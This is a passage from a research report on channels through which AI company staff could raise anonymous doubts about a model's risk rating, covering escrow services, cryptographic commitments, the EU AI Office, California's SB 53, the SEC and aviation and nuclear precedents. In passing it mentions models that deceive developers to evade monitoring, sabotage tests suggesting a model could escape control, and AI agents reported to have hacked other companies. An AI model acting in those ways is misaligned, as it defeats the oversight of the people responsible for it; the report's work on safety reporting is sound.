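Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* states that 62% of people who opened an account at its partner campuses completed a record. Students sent 13.7% of completed records to their college and entered 30.1% into the matching escrow. Of the records entered in escrow that year, 15% matched, compared with 10% over the whole period since 2015. About 4.5% of completed records therefore matched, roughly a third of the share that students sent directly to their college.

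Low use probably explains much of this, since a match needs two people who know about the system. Only 9.1% of undergraduates with access had ever visited the site. Callisto also found that survivors who visited were six times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, but people already thinking of reporting are more likely to look for such a site.

The numbers were also small. The New York Health Foundation counts 280 records in 2018–19, with 87 "submitted into a match". These 87 are more likely to be records entered for matching than records that matched, although the foundation describes them as repeat perpetrators, because they make up 31% of the total, almost the same share that students had entered for matching the year before.

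Callisto later opened a new version, Vault, to anyone with an American university email address. It asked users for their own contact details, the state where the incident took place, and a phone number, email address or social media handle that identified the perpetrator. A legal counsellor reviewed each match and then contacted the survivors separately, who decided what to do next.

A match in Callisto's system is stronger evidence than a match among readers of a risk report, because two students who name the same man are usually describing separate incidents, while two engineers who doubt the same claim may be interpreting the same table.

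Callisto's finances were its weak point. During a funding crisis in 2024 it stopped accepting new accounts and warned that it would have to delete the data if it dissolved. Donors rescued it, but Ryan (2026), a board member, writes in *On Cornell, the culture of impunity, a solution that worked* that the reporting portal closed earlier in 2026. On 28 October she said the organisation had about a month to find major new funding. An engineer whose statement is due for release in two years needs an agent that will still exist then, or a second agent with instructions to take over.

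### Psst's Safe for technology workers

Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, opened a similar service for technology and government staff in January 2025. According to Psst, people who deposit information in its online Safe can ask for a lawyer at once, keep the information encrypted until it matches another deposit, or store a dated record that nobody else reads.

At launch, depositors picked their industry, employer and subject from menus, and Psst's lawyers checked for matches. TIME reported that both matched depositors had to consent before Psst put them in touch, and that a lawyer had access to the decryption key. Depositors therefore had to trust Psst's staff as well as its software. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder, wanted to automate the matching so that "even I don't see it unless there's a match".

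Gibson told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees. One came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who later sued Meta over alleged security flaws. Psst does not appear to have published how many deposits matched. With 55 people spread over many employers and subjects, very few may have.

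The Safe is for people who have facts to report, and Psst asks them to describe their concern in detail. An engineer could deposit a doubt without supporting facts, but Psst's lawyers would have little to compare it with.

### Proving employment without giving a name

Three anonymous statements are worth little if one prankster could have written them all. In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes that let Psst's depositors prove where they work. Nora Trapp, an engineer there, describes three methods:

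- The depositor connects to Psst from the office. Large companies own known blocks of internet addresses, so Psst can recognise the network and issue a signed token saying that someone inside the company visited. To hide the visit from the employer, the connection appears to go to an ordinary website, which passes it on to Psst.
- She logs in to a site such as LinkedIn that has already verified her work email. A browser extension produces cryptographic proof of that verification while hiding her name. This also works for former employees.
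- She emails herself a randomly generated grocery list from her work account to her personal one. The company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature to each outgoing message. She uploads the email, and the verifying server checks the signature and the list.

Each method has weaknesses. Visitors might connect from an office network, and an employer that manages the engineer's laptop may be able to identify the disguised connection. Psst warns people not to visit its *Safe* from a work device or network. The grocery list stays in the company's mail records, where a security team that knows the trick could look for it. The signed email also normally shows the sender's address, so the engineer has to trust the server that checks the email.

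All three methods prove only that she works for the company, as thousands of others do. If her doubt is about a risk report, the agent needs to know that she is one of the report's thirty readers and that she has deposited only one statement. The blind signatures described for surveys would prove both, but they require the company's help.

The Harvard team also designed the Rendezvous Protocol, which matches deposits without a trusted reader. The depositor's device encrypts her statement so that only the chosen recipient can read it, then splits the result into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. She labels the deposit with her employer and a subject, and the Applied Social Media Lab gives "AI safety" as an example. When enough deposits carry the same labels, each server sends its fragments to the recipient, who needs only some of them to rebuild the statement.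 A single dishonest server therefore can't open a statement early or block its release. But matching labels don't show whether two "AI safety" deposits concern the same model, so someone still has to read them after the release.

### Publishing a hash instead

The engineer can also prove when she first had her doubt without giving the text to anyone. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the text can recompute the string, but there is no known practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that give the same string under a modern function such as SHA-256. She would take these steps:

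1. Write a dated statement and add a long random number.
2. Compute the hash of the two together.
3. Publish the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain.
4. Reveal the statement and the number later, so that anyone can check them against the hash.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. Scientists once did something similar with anagrams. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters in 1676 and revealed the sentence two years later. Her statement is short, so without the random number the company could hash thousands of likely sentences and check whether any matched hers.

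A commitment proves that a text existed on a certain date, but not that its author believed it. Someone could publish one hash of "this rating is too low" and another of "this rating is about right", then reveal whichever turned out better. With ten yes-or-no forecasts, they could publish 1,024 hashes to cover every combination, then reveal only the one that got all ten right.

To prevent this, an outside evaluator could accept one hash from each verified reader, set a date by which everyone must reveal their text, and publish how many people failed to do so. But the engineer would have to reveal her text by that date whether or not anyone else shares her doubt, so she would lose the protection of a matching escrow.

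If she keeps the only copy, she can also lose it or become too afraid to reveal it. Until she reveals the statement, a decision-maker can learn nothing about the model from her hash.

### A statement with no company facts

For a matching escrow, the engineer and her colleagues should all deposit the same text. The agent then has no difficulty deciding what matches, and nobody's writing style gives them away. An outside evaluator could offer this statement to all thirty readers:

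> I have read the risk report the company published on 1 March. I have less confidence in its rating of catastrophic risk than the report expresses. I think someone independent of the company should review the rating before anyone relies on it again. I give no reasons, and this statement does not describe any unpublished test, document or conversation. I am depositing it on 8 March.

The statement mentions only a public document. The agent can verify that the writer has read the confidential version and say so in a covering note, so the statement leaves this out. It also leaves out any probability, which could hint at the evidence. If the deposit date could help identify someone, the agent should remove it before release and say only that all the statements predate the release.

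The agent would send the statements, without names, to the board and the outside evaluator once it had three. If it didn't have three by 1 June, it would ask each depositor whether to send her statement alone or delete it.

Even this statement carries some risk, because managers may guess who deposited it. If they assume the three depositors are among four known critics of the model, each critic has a 75% chance of being a depositor.

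### Deposits, privilege and court orders

If the engineer deposits a confidential test result, she has probably made a disclosure under her contract, even if the agent promises to keep it sealed. She could argue that nobody learns anything from an encrypted file, but many agreements also forbid staff to copy or remove confidential material, and no court appears to have ruled on such an encrypted deposit. A statement of doubt that contains no confidential information avoids most of the problem, though a non-disparagement clause could still cover it because the agent is a third party.

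She is better protected if the agent is a lawyer. The trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports of suspected crimes to a lawyer, and American law also generally protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. According to Psst, depositors who ask to be contacted, now or after a match, confirm that they are seeking legal advice, which makes their information privileged. Those who only store a private record do not confirm this.

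A court would look at the purpose of the deposit as well as the wording of the form. American courts generally don't treat a message as privileged if the client wants the lawyer to pass it on to others, and an escrowed statement is meant to be passed on. The engineer's questions to her lawyer about whether she may lawfully deposit it are much more likely to be privileged. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. The company's lawyers could therefore ask the engineer under oath what she knew about the test, but not what she told her lawyer about it.

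In Britain, section 43D of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker from retaliation for a disclosure made while obtaining legal advice. As with other protected disclosures under the Act, a bare doubt would probably not qualify for protection.

A court can order an agent to hand over what it holds, unless privilege or another rule prevents it. To find out who deposited a statement, a company could sue them as unknown defendants and then demand their names from the agent. American courts put some limits on this. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court refused to unmask an anonymous online critic of a company executive because the executive had not produced enough evidence of libel. But an employer may find it easier to show a breach of contract than libel, because it doesn't have to prove that the statement was false.

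An escrow agent can hand over only what it holds. TIME noted that an opponent could sue Psst for its decryption key. Under the Rendezvous Protocol, the company would need court orders against the operators of several servers to collect enough fragments, and another order against the recipient who holds the key. Placing the servers in different countries would make this slower and more expensive. None of these designs protects the engineer if a court orders her to produce her own copy or to say whether she made a deposit.

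The employer should never be the escrow agent. Ayres and Unkovic advise keeping the escrow legally separate from the institution it serves, partly because many employees have a right to see records used in decisions about them and partly because an employer may press the agent for information. An agent who doesn't know the depositors' names can't disclose them, but can still check eligibility with blind signatures and contact depositors through an anonymous mailbox.

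### When a doubt arrives too late

A dangerous model may be in use long before the condition is met. Suppose the thirty readers each have a 10% chance of depositing within 60 days of receiving the report, with each day equally likely, and the company launches on day 20. The agent has a 59% chance of receiving three statements by day 60, but only an 8% chance by launch. If the engineer had gone straight to a director, the company could have reviewed the rating before the launch.

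Ayres and Unkovic accept the delay because they expect most depositors to be people who would otherwise say nothing. Whether an escrow helps depends on how many depositors would otherwise have spoken openly. In their simulation, with 10% of victims willing to complain directly, the benefit disappeared once between 25% and 30% of those people used the escrow instead. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for AI companies. Executives may also take a lone open objection less seriously, reasoning that a real problem would have reached the threshold. Ayres and Unkovic feared that authorities would treat single complaints of harassment that way.

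The agent could avoid much of the delay by opening the escrow when the thirty readers receive the report and closing it two days before executives decide on the launch. Everyone would have the same short period to deposit statements, and the agent could deliver any that match before the decision. This works only if readers have enough time to study the report and the company does not bring the decision forward.

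Depositors should also be free to go ahead alone at any time, as Ayres and Unkovic recommend. They suggest that agents warn depositors when a legal deadline is near, and an agent could do the same before a launch. An engineer who learns that her statement is still unmatched can then decide whether to sign it. If she thinks the model could kill people within days, she should take the facts to someone with the power to stop it instead of waiting for colleagues.

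## Regulator hotlines and the reporting lines behind them

Unlike a survey organiser, market operator or escrow agent, a regulator can demand the evidence behind a safety claim. The engineer may therefore only need to tell an official what to ask the company for, without handing over the sabotage test that worries her. Whether anyone acts on her report depends on the office she writes to, because some officials can pursue a danger alone, while others need a suspected breach of the law.

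### One report to the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online whistleblower tool, the first in the world meant specifically for AI staff, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. The Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), adds former employees. The Office also accepts reports from people outside the EU, so an engineer in San Francisco can use the tool.

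Her report would go through these steps:

1. She writes it in any official EU language and attaches documents if she wants to. She doesn't have to give her name.
2. The tool gives her a secure inbox. The Office confirms receipt there within seven working days, and tells her within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers.
3. Officials send follow-up questions to the inbox, and she can answer them without identifying herself.
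4. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the Office tells her what it has done.

When she writes to the inbox, she can disclose very little at first. If an official asks whether she has read the full risk report, she can decide then whether answering "yes" would make her too easy to identify. AIWI reports that three staff members receive all the reports and need her consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. AIWI advised on the channel's policies and acknowledges that it can't verify these protections in practice.

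The European Commission runs both a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool for the AI Act, and an employee has to pick the right one. The complaint tool requires complainants to give their names and doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model developers. The whistleblower tool's address, as given by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, belongs to Integrity Line, a commercial platform that also hosts OpenAI's and Meta's own reporting lines, so she should check whose form she has open.

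Staff can report a doubt to the EU AI Office without proof. Besides possible breaches, the Office invites reports on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that reports may also concern a company's internal governance. However, EU law protects staff from retaliation only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

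### What the Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It would normally begin by asking the company for documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. Officials can write a much better request if they know what kind of test to ask about, rather than only that somebody is worried.

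The Office can also evaluate the model itself. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may appoint independent experts and request access through the company's programming interface or to source code. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the legal wording, which allows an evaluation on two grounds. The Office may check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents don't settle the question, or investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The second ground doesn't require a suspected breach, so a well-explained doubt about a model's safety could in principle help to start an evaluation.

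Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request safeguards, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The Office has started to use these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. In October, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches, and Constantin (2026) gives both sides in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. No public information connects these steps to a whistleblower.

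The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received.

### California's officials

SB 53 lets the engineer take a warning outside the company to "the Attorney General" or "a federal authority". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the wording doesn't specify which attorney general it means, or whether a member of Congress counts. The state attorney general is the safer choice. The law also lets her use the whistleblower hotline that the state attorney general's office already runs for every industry.

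The attorney general refers hotline calls to whichever authority is responsible, but there may be no responsible authority for a warning that alleges no violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

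The engineer's report is more useful to the attorney general if she alleges that the company made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because the state can then sue for up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. LawAI points out that AI companies often hire contractors to test their models.

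Anyone, including a contractor, may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most such incidents involve harm that has already happened, so this route usually doesn't suit doubts about future harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), officials must review reports from companies but only "may" review those from the public.

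SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. It does not require the attorney general to accept anonymous reports or keep the sender's name confidential. The attorney general may also pass a report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. California has not yet published figures on how often employees make reports, because the attorney general's yearly anonymised summaries begin in 2027.

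### The internal line that SB 53 requires

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting line inside the company. The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions, but other companies have probably met them since with newer models.

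An employee responsible for managing critical safety risks may use the line if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of SB 53. This standard is easier to meet than the "reasonable cause" she needs for protection from retaliation. The company must then update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused.

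Her managers therefore can't keep her doubt from the board indefinitely, but they may be able to do so until after a launch. A report filed just after one quarterly briefing could wait almost three months for the next.

The line is also less anonymous than it sounds. LawAI warns that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying. If a company opens the line only to staff the law covers, the number of people who could have written a report might shrink from 4,000 employees to a safety team of 40.

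### Tips to the SEC

The SEC handles possible violations of securities law, so a doubt about a model is not enough on its own. The engineer would have to allege that the company misled investors, for example by repeating a "very low" rating to them despite having results that contradicted it. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the agency a combined $400,000 for exaggerating how they used AI. Those statements were about what the technology did, and it would be harder to prove that a statement about its safety was false.

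If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous and still qualify has to report through a lawyer. She signs her report under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer checks her identity, keeps the signed form and sends the SEC a version without her name. The SEC then knows that a real person has sworn to the report and that a lawyer knows who she is. Her sworn statement is also a signal in Spence's sense, because she risks prosecution only if she invented the doubt. Other hotlines could copy this arrangement without offering rewards.

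A tip to the EU doesn't count as a tip to the SEC. AIWI says American staff may report to both without losing SEC protection, but they have to follow the SEC's procedure separately.

### British recipients

British law lists official bodies, called prescribed persons, that may receive whistleblowers' reports on particular subjects. None appears to cover AI safety in general. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has the expertise but does not appear to be on the list.

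An engineer in London would have to fit her doubt to an existing regulator's remit. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from people's work, but local councils enforce safety law in most offices, so a warning about a model might go to an environmental health officer. The Information Commissioner covers personal data. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could consider whether a listed company had misled investors. She could also write to any member of Parliament about a subject on the list.

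As with any protected disclosure in Britain, a staff member must supply information but need not allege a breach of law. She must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within the recipient's remit. The FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* (2026) at least shows, for reports as a group, how they arrived, what they were about and what level of action the regulator took.

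### Five ways to word the same doubt

Suppose the engineer thinks the risk report of 1 March gives too low a rating, partly because of an unpublished sabotage test in February.

| Recipient | Is a bare doubt enough? | What she could write |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, to file a report | "I doubt that the company has properly assessed this model's systemic risk, as Article 55 requires. Please ask for every sabotage test of it, including any that the report leaves out." |
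| California attorney general | No. She needs information about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | "The report of 1 March calls the risk of losing control of this model 'very low'. I believe this is materially misleading, because it omits a test that points the other way." |
| The company's SB 53 line | Probably not, but a good-faith belief in the danger is enough if she gives information | "The February sabotage test suggests that this model could escape our control and cause mass casualties. Please show the result to the directors." |
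| SEC | No. She must describe a possible securities violation | "The company repeated this rating to investors in April. It already had a test result that contradicted it." |
| A prescribed person in Britain | No, although she need not allege a violation | "A test in February suggests that this model could endanger the public. I can describe the result and say who reviewed it." |

The message to the AI Office would reveal very little if it leaked, because AI companies say publicly that they run sabotage tests. It still gives an official something to demand. The other four messages disclose that a particular result exists, so she should send them only to recipients covered by whistleblower law.

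### What the companies' own policies offer

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points in its summer 2026 index. It used published policies and the companies' survey answers, and gave zero wherever it found no information. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged between 4.7 and 5.7 out of 10. xAI averaged 1.0, and the other four averaged 0.5 or less.

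| Scored from 0 to 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure two-way contact with anonymous reporters | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate route for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Confirmation within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Right to appeal against the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Covers deception of evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
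| Measures how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for two-way contact are awkward for any company subject to SB 53, because it can hardly send monthly updates to an anonymous employee without a way to reach her. Some of these companies may have a way but not describe it. OpenAI told the Institute that its policy allows anonymous reports with technical protections.

OpenAI's policy is the most open to concerns that a model is dangerous. In its survey answers, the company said the policy covers credible safety concerns, including loss of control, that may not violate any specific policy. It did not select the options for misleading communications about AI capabilities or for gaps between public claims and internal practice. The policy therefore clearly covers an OpenAI engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, but one who thinks the system card overstates the evidence may have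 to rely on SB 53.

Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its scaling policy, so the engineer would do best to name the commitment she thinks the company has broken, such as a promised test. Google has no public whistleblowing policy for its AI staff beyond its general code of conduct, and the Institute scored the company largely on Google's own survey answers. Meta was still writing its procedure for catastrophic risk when the Institute collected its evidence. Under that plan, reports would ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If those two are also responsible for the company's safety claims, they would be judging criticism of their own work.

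None of the nine companies received any points for checking on reporters after an investigation ends. The Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. If an AI company did the same, its staff could see whether anyone uses its reporting line.

### Aviation reports without names

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots did not want to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

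A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who reports a hazard or mistake to NASA writes her name and telephone number on a separate strip. NASA's analysts can call her to clear up details before they date-stamp the strip and return it to her. They keep no copy of her name and remove details that could identify her from the report. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity, but its promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

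The stamped strip can also save her licence. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, it records the violation but doesn't fine or suspend her, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

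NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Reporters don't have to prove anything, and many describe only a confusing chart or a badly placed sign. Analysts look for recurring hazards and alert whoever can fix them, but the system can't order a repair. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't measure how common a hazard is.

Two parts of this design, the removal of names and the immunity, would be hard to copy for AI. Removing names protects people who report when thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a report about monitoring in an unreleased model might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even after careful editing. The FAA can grant immunity because it imposes the penalty itself. An AI engineer mostly fears her employer, and a regulator can't waive the company's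 right to enforce a contract unless a statute allows it.

A neutral office that questions people who report concerns and then deletes their names would still be useful. It could tell the AI Office that three people at two companies distrust the same kind of sabotage test, without identifying them.

### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for its own staff that comes closer to the engineer's problem. Its differing professional opinion process is for employees who disagree with an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy question. They don't have to allege misconduct. The usual steps are:

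1. The employee tries to settle the disagreement with her managers.
2. She files a signed statement that sets out the agency's position, her own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course.
3. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who were not involved in the decision. The panel normally has three members, one of them from a list she proposes.
4. The panel reports, and the senior manager gives her a written decision.
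5. She can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

The process can give employees a clear answer they dislike. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown it could withstand earthquakes on newly assessed faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. But he received a reasoned reply, and outsiders could read both sides.

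The process can also be very slow. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, raised concerns in 1991 about cracks in steam generator tubes. The agency's advisory committee reported on his concerns in 2001 and found merit in several of them.

Staff have not always trusted the process. An internal NRC study in 2018 described fear of reprisal among employees with differing views, and some who had used the formal procedures said they had received worse appraisals or lost assignments. In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers petitioned it as private citizens about a design flaw in reactors' power supplies, using a procedure open to the public. The process requires employees to sign their names, so it depends on managers not punishing them for disagreeing.

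An AI company could adopt most of these steps without new legislation. Anthropic already sends internal criticism of its risk reports to the board. The NRC's process would add an independent panel, a written answer and an appeal. The engineer would have to give up her anonymity, but her statement would count as a verified doubt from someone who had read the evidence. A company planning a launch would need a far shorter timetable, perhaps two weeks for the panel to report.

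### Overload, grievances, expertise and silence

Hotlines can receive more reports than their staff can read. Beri and Baker (2026) report in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and that 47 whistleblowers received an award. They cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips. With 40 employees, each would handle about 620 tips a year, or two to three every working day. But two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips, and without those, each employee would handle about one a day.

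An AI hotline would serve far fewer people. If 5,000 people at the leading companies could use one and 2% of them did so each year, it would receive about two reports a week. The main task would be understanding each report, which favours an eligibility rule like the EU's over a line open to anyone.

Some reporters will have a grudge. Beri and Baker found signs of one in at least a third of 30 well-known whistleblowing cases, and moral motives in at least 87%. All 30 reports succeeded, so someone with a grudge can still be right. The sample can't show how often resentful people are wrong, because it leaves out failed reports. Officials can avoid much of the problem by checking the evidence before the motive. If the engineer's message leads them to request every sabotage test, the results will be the same whether she wrote out of duty or because she missed a promotion.

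A shortage of technical staff is harder to fix. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at more than 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is few people to check several companies' work, but probably enough to recognise a serious report, and the Office can appoint outside experts. LawAI says California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services still need access to such expertise, so someone writing to them should explain why a result matters as well as what it was.

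Beri and Baker also suggest an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The AI Office already offers some advice on whether its channel is appropriate. An engineer who can't tell whether a surprising result is alarming or routine might resolve the doubt by talking to an expert before anyone opens an investigation.

Many reporters hear nothing after they file, which discourages further reports. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act. Regulators often have good reasons for silence, since an investigation involves other people's confidential information and a company that learns of it early could destroy evidence. They can still confirm receipt and say whether a case is open, as the AI Office promises to do. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to do either. NASA doesn't send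 verdicts on individual reports, but it publishes a monthly newsletter of edited reports, which shows pilots that somebody reads them.

The AI Office has three months to give feedback, and the engineer may also not have that long. She should put the planned launch date in her first message, even though the date is confidential, because an official who doesn't know it can't put her report ahead of the others.

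## What research on other organisations shows about which warnings are heeded

A decision-maker heeds a warning when she receives it, believes it enough to think the danger more likely than before, and then does something she would not otherwise have done, such as ordering a test or delaying a launch. A director who orders a second review because of an engineer's warning has heeded it, even if she then keeps the original rating.

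Losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of warnings reach a decision-maker, who believes half of them and acts on half of those she believes. Only 20% of warnings then lead to action. A careful official may also investigate a warning she doubts, so action doesn't always depend on belief.

The research is about ordinary companies and deals mostly with fraud and accidents. Nearly all of it concerns people who allege facts, so it is a weaker guide to what happens when someone reports only a doubt.

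### Whether anyone picks up

The best test of the first step is *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), a field study by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes sent four inquiries about possible misconduct to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies, covering accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. At 20% of the companies he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email. More than 90% of companies still answered promptly, and most wanted more detail before giving advice.

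The study measures how hotlines respond to questions about alleged facts but doesn't test what causes a good response. Soltes asked for guidance, which is easier to give than an investigation. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT who found more than seven hotline calls, going back two years, about a single theft scheme. Nobody had properly investigated them. The manager thought acting on the first call might have cut the loss from over $100,000 to $7,000.

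### Anonymous allegations and the people who judge them

For the second step, researchers have run experiments in which people read an invented allegation from either a named or an anonymous source. The best-known experiment can no longer be used as evidence. In it, James Hunton and Jacob Rose reported that directors on audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, found anonymous allegations less credible and committed fewer resources to investigating them. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), a press release from Rose's university, UNH, gave the sample size as 83.

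The journal retracted the paper in 2015. Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence that they were valid. His former university had also found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Rose told Retraction Watch, in *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), that he had asked for the retraction himself. The experiment is therefore not evidence that directors discount anonymous allegations, though they may well do so.

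In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) gave a case of alleged accounting fraud to 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 of their deputies. Participants rated anonymous reports as less credible but did not commit significantly fewer resources to investigating them. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside. However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If half the participants read each kind of report, it had only about an even chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations.

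Guthrie also varied whether the alleged fraud had exploited weaknesses in controls that the auditors had already evaluated. Participants found the report less credible if it had. *Chief audit executives' evaluations of whistle-blowing allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), the published version of the study, adds that participants committed more resources to those cases, although the 2008 summary reported no significant difference. An executive who approved a safety rating may likewise be slow to believe criticism of it, but might still order a check.

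Warnings seem more credible when the recipient can question the sender. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, showed investigators simulated messages from whistleblowers. The investigators found anonymous senders less credible than named ones when the messages went only one way. When they read a dialogue between a whistleblower and an investigator, the difference was not statistically significant. They allocated similar sums to anonymous and named reports. These findings are a point in favour of secure inboxes like the EU AI Office's.

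One experiment did show an effect on intentions to act. In *External investigators' follow-up intentions when whistleblowers report healthcare fraud* (Kaplan, Lanier and colleagues, 2020), experienced healthcare investigators read a report of billing fraud. They were less inclined to follow it up when it was anonymous, and the lower credibility of the anonymous report accounted for the whole difference.

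Because these researchers controlled who read which version, their results show that anonymity itself lowers credibility. They disagree about whether it also reduces follow-up, and none of them observed a real investigation. Every sender in their studies alleged a fraud that an investigator could look into. An engineer who sends an unsigned doubt without reasons gives the recipient much less to check, so anonymity will probably lower her credibility more.

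### What companies do with the reports they receive

Complaints from staff often prove true. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors* surveyed 129 chief internal auditors at American manufacturers. Of these, 71% had received complaints in the previous two years, and investigations found 65% of the complaints to be true. The auditors reported these figures themselves, and the complaints were factual allegations.

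Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied a much larger set of records from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), their own summary, covers more than 900 listed companies. They compared how actively staff used each company's system with what happened to the company afterwards. The measure of use included the number of reports, and a one-standard-deviation increase went with these differences:

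| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes a version of the study that used nearly two million reports and also examined fines. It again linked more reporting to better outcomes.

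Stubben and Welch think that managers use the reports to fix problems early. If a large number of reports mainly meant that a company had serious problems, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. But the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits is only a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable and, in a subsample, had stronger governance. The researchers couldn't read the reports, most of which probably alleged facts about matters such as theft or harassment. Their results are little help in judging whether any particular report changed a decision, but they are a good reason for a board not to treat a rise in reports as bad news in itself.

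### How well staff impressions predict trouble

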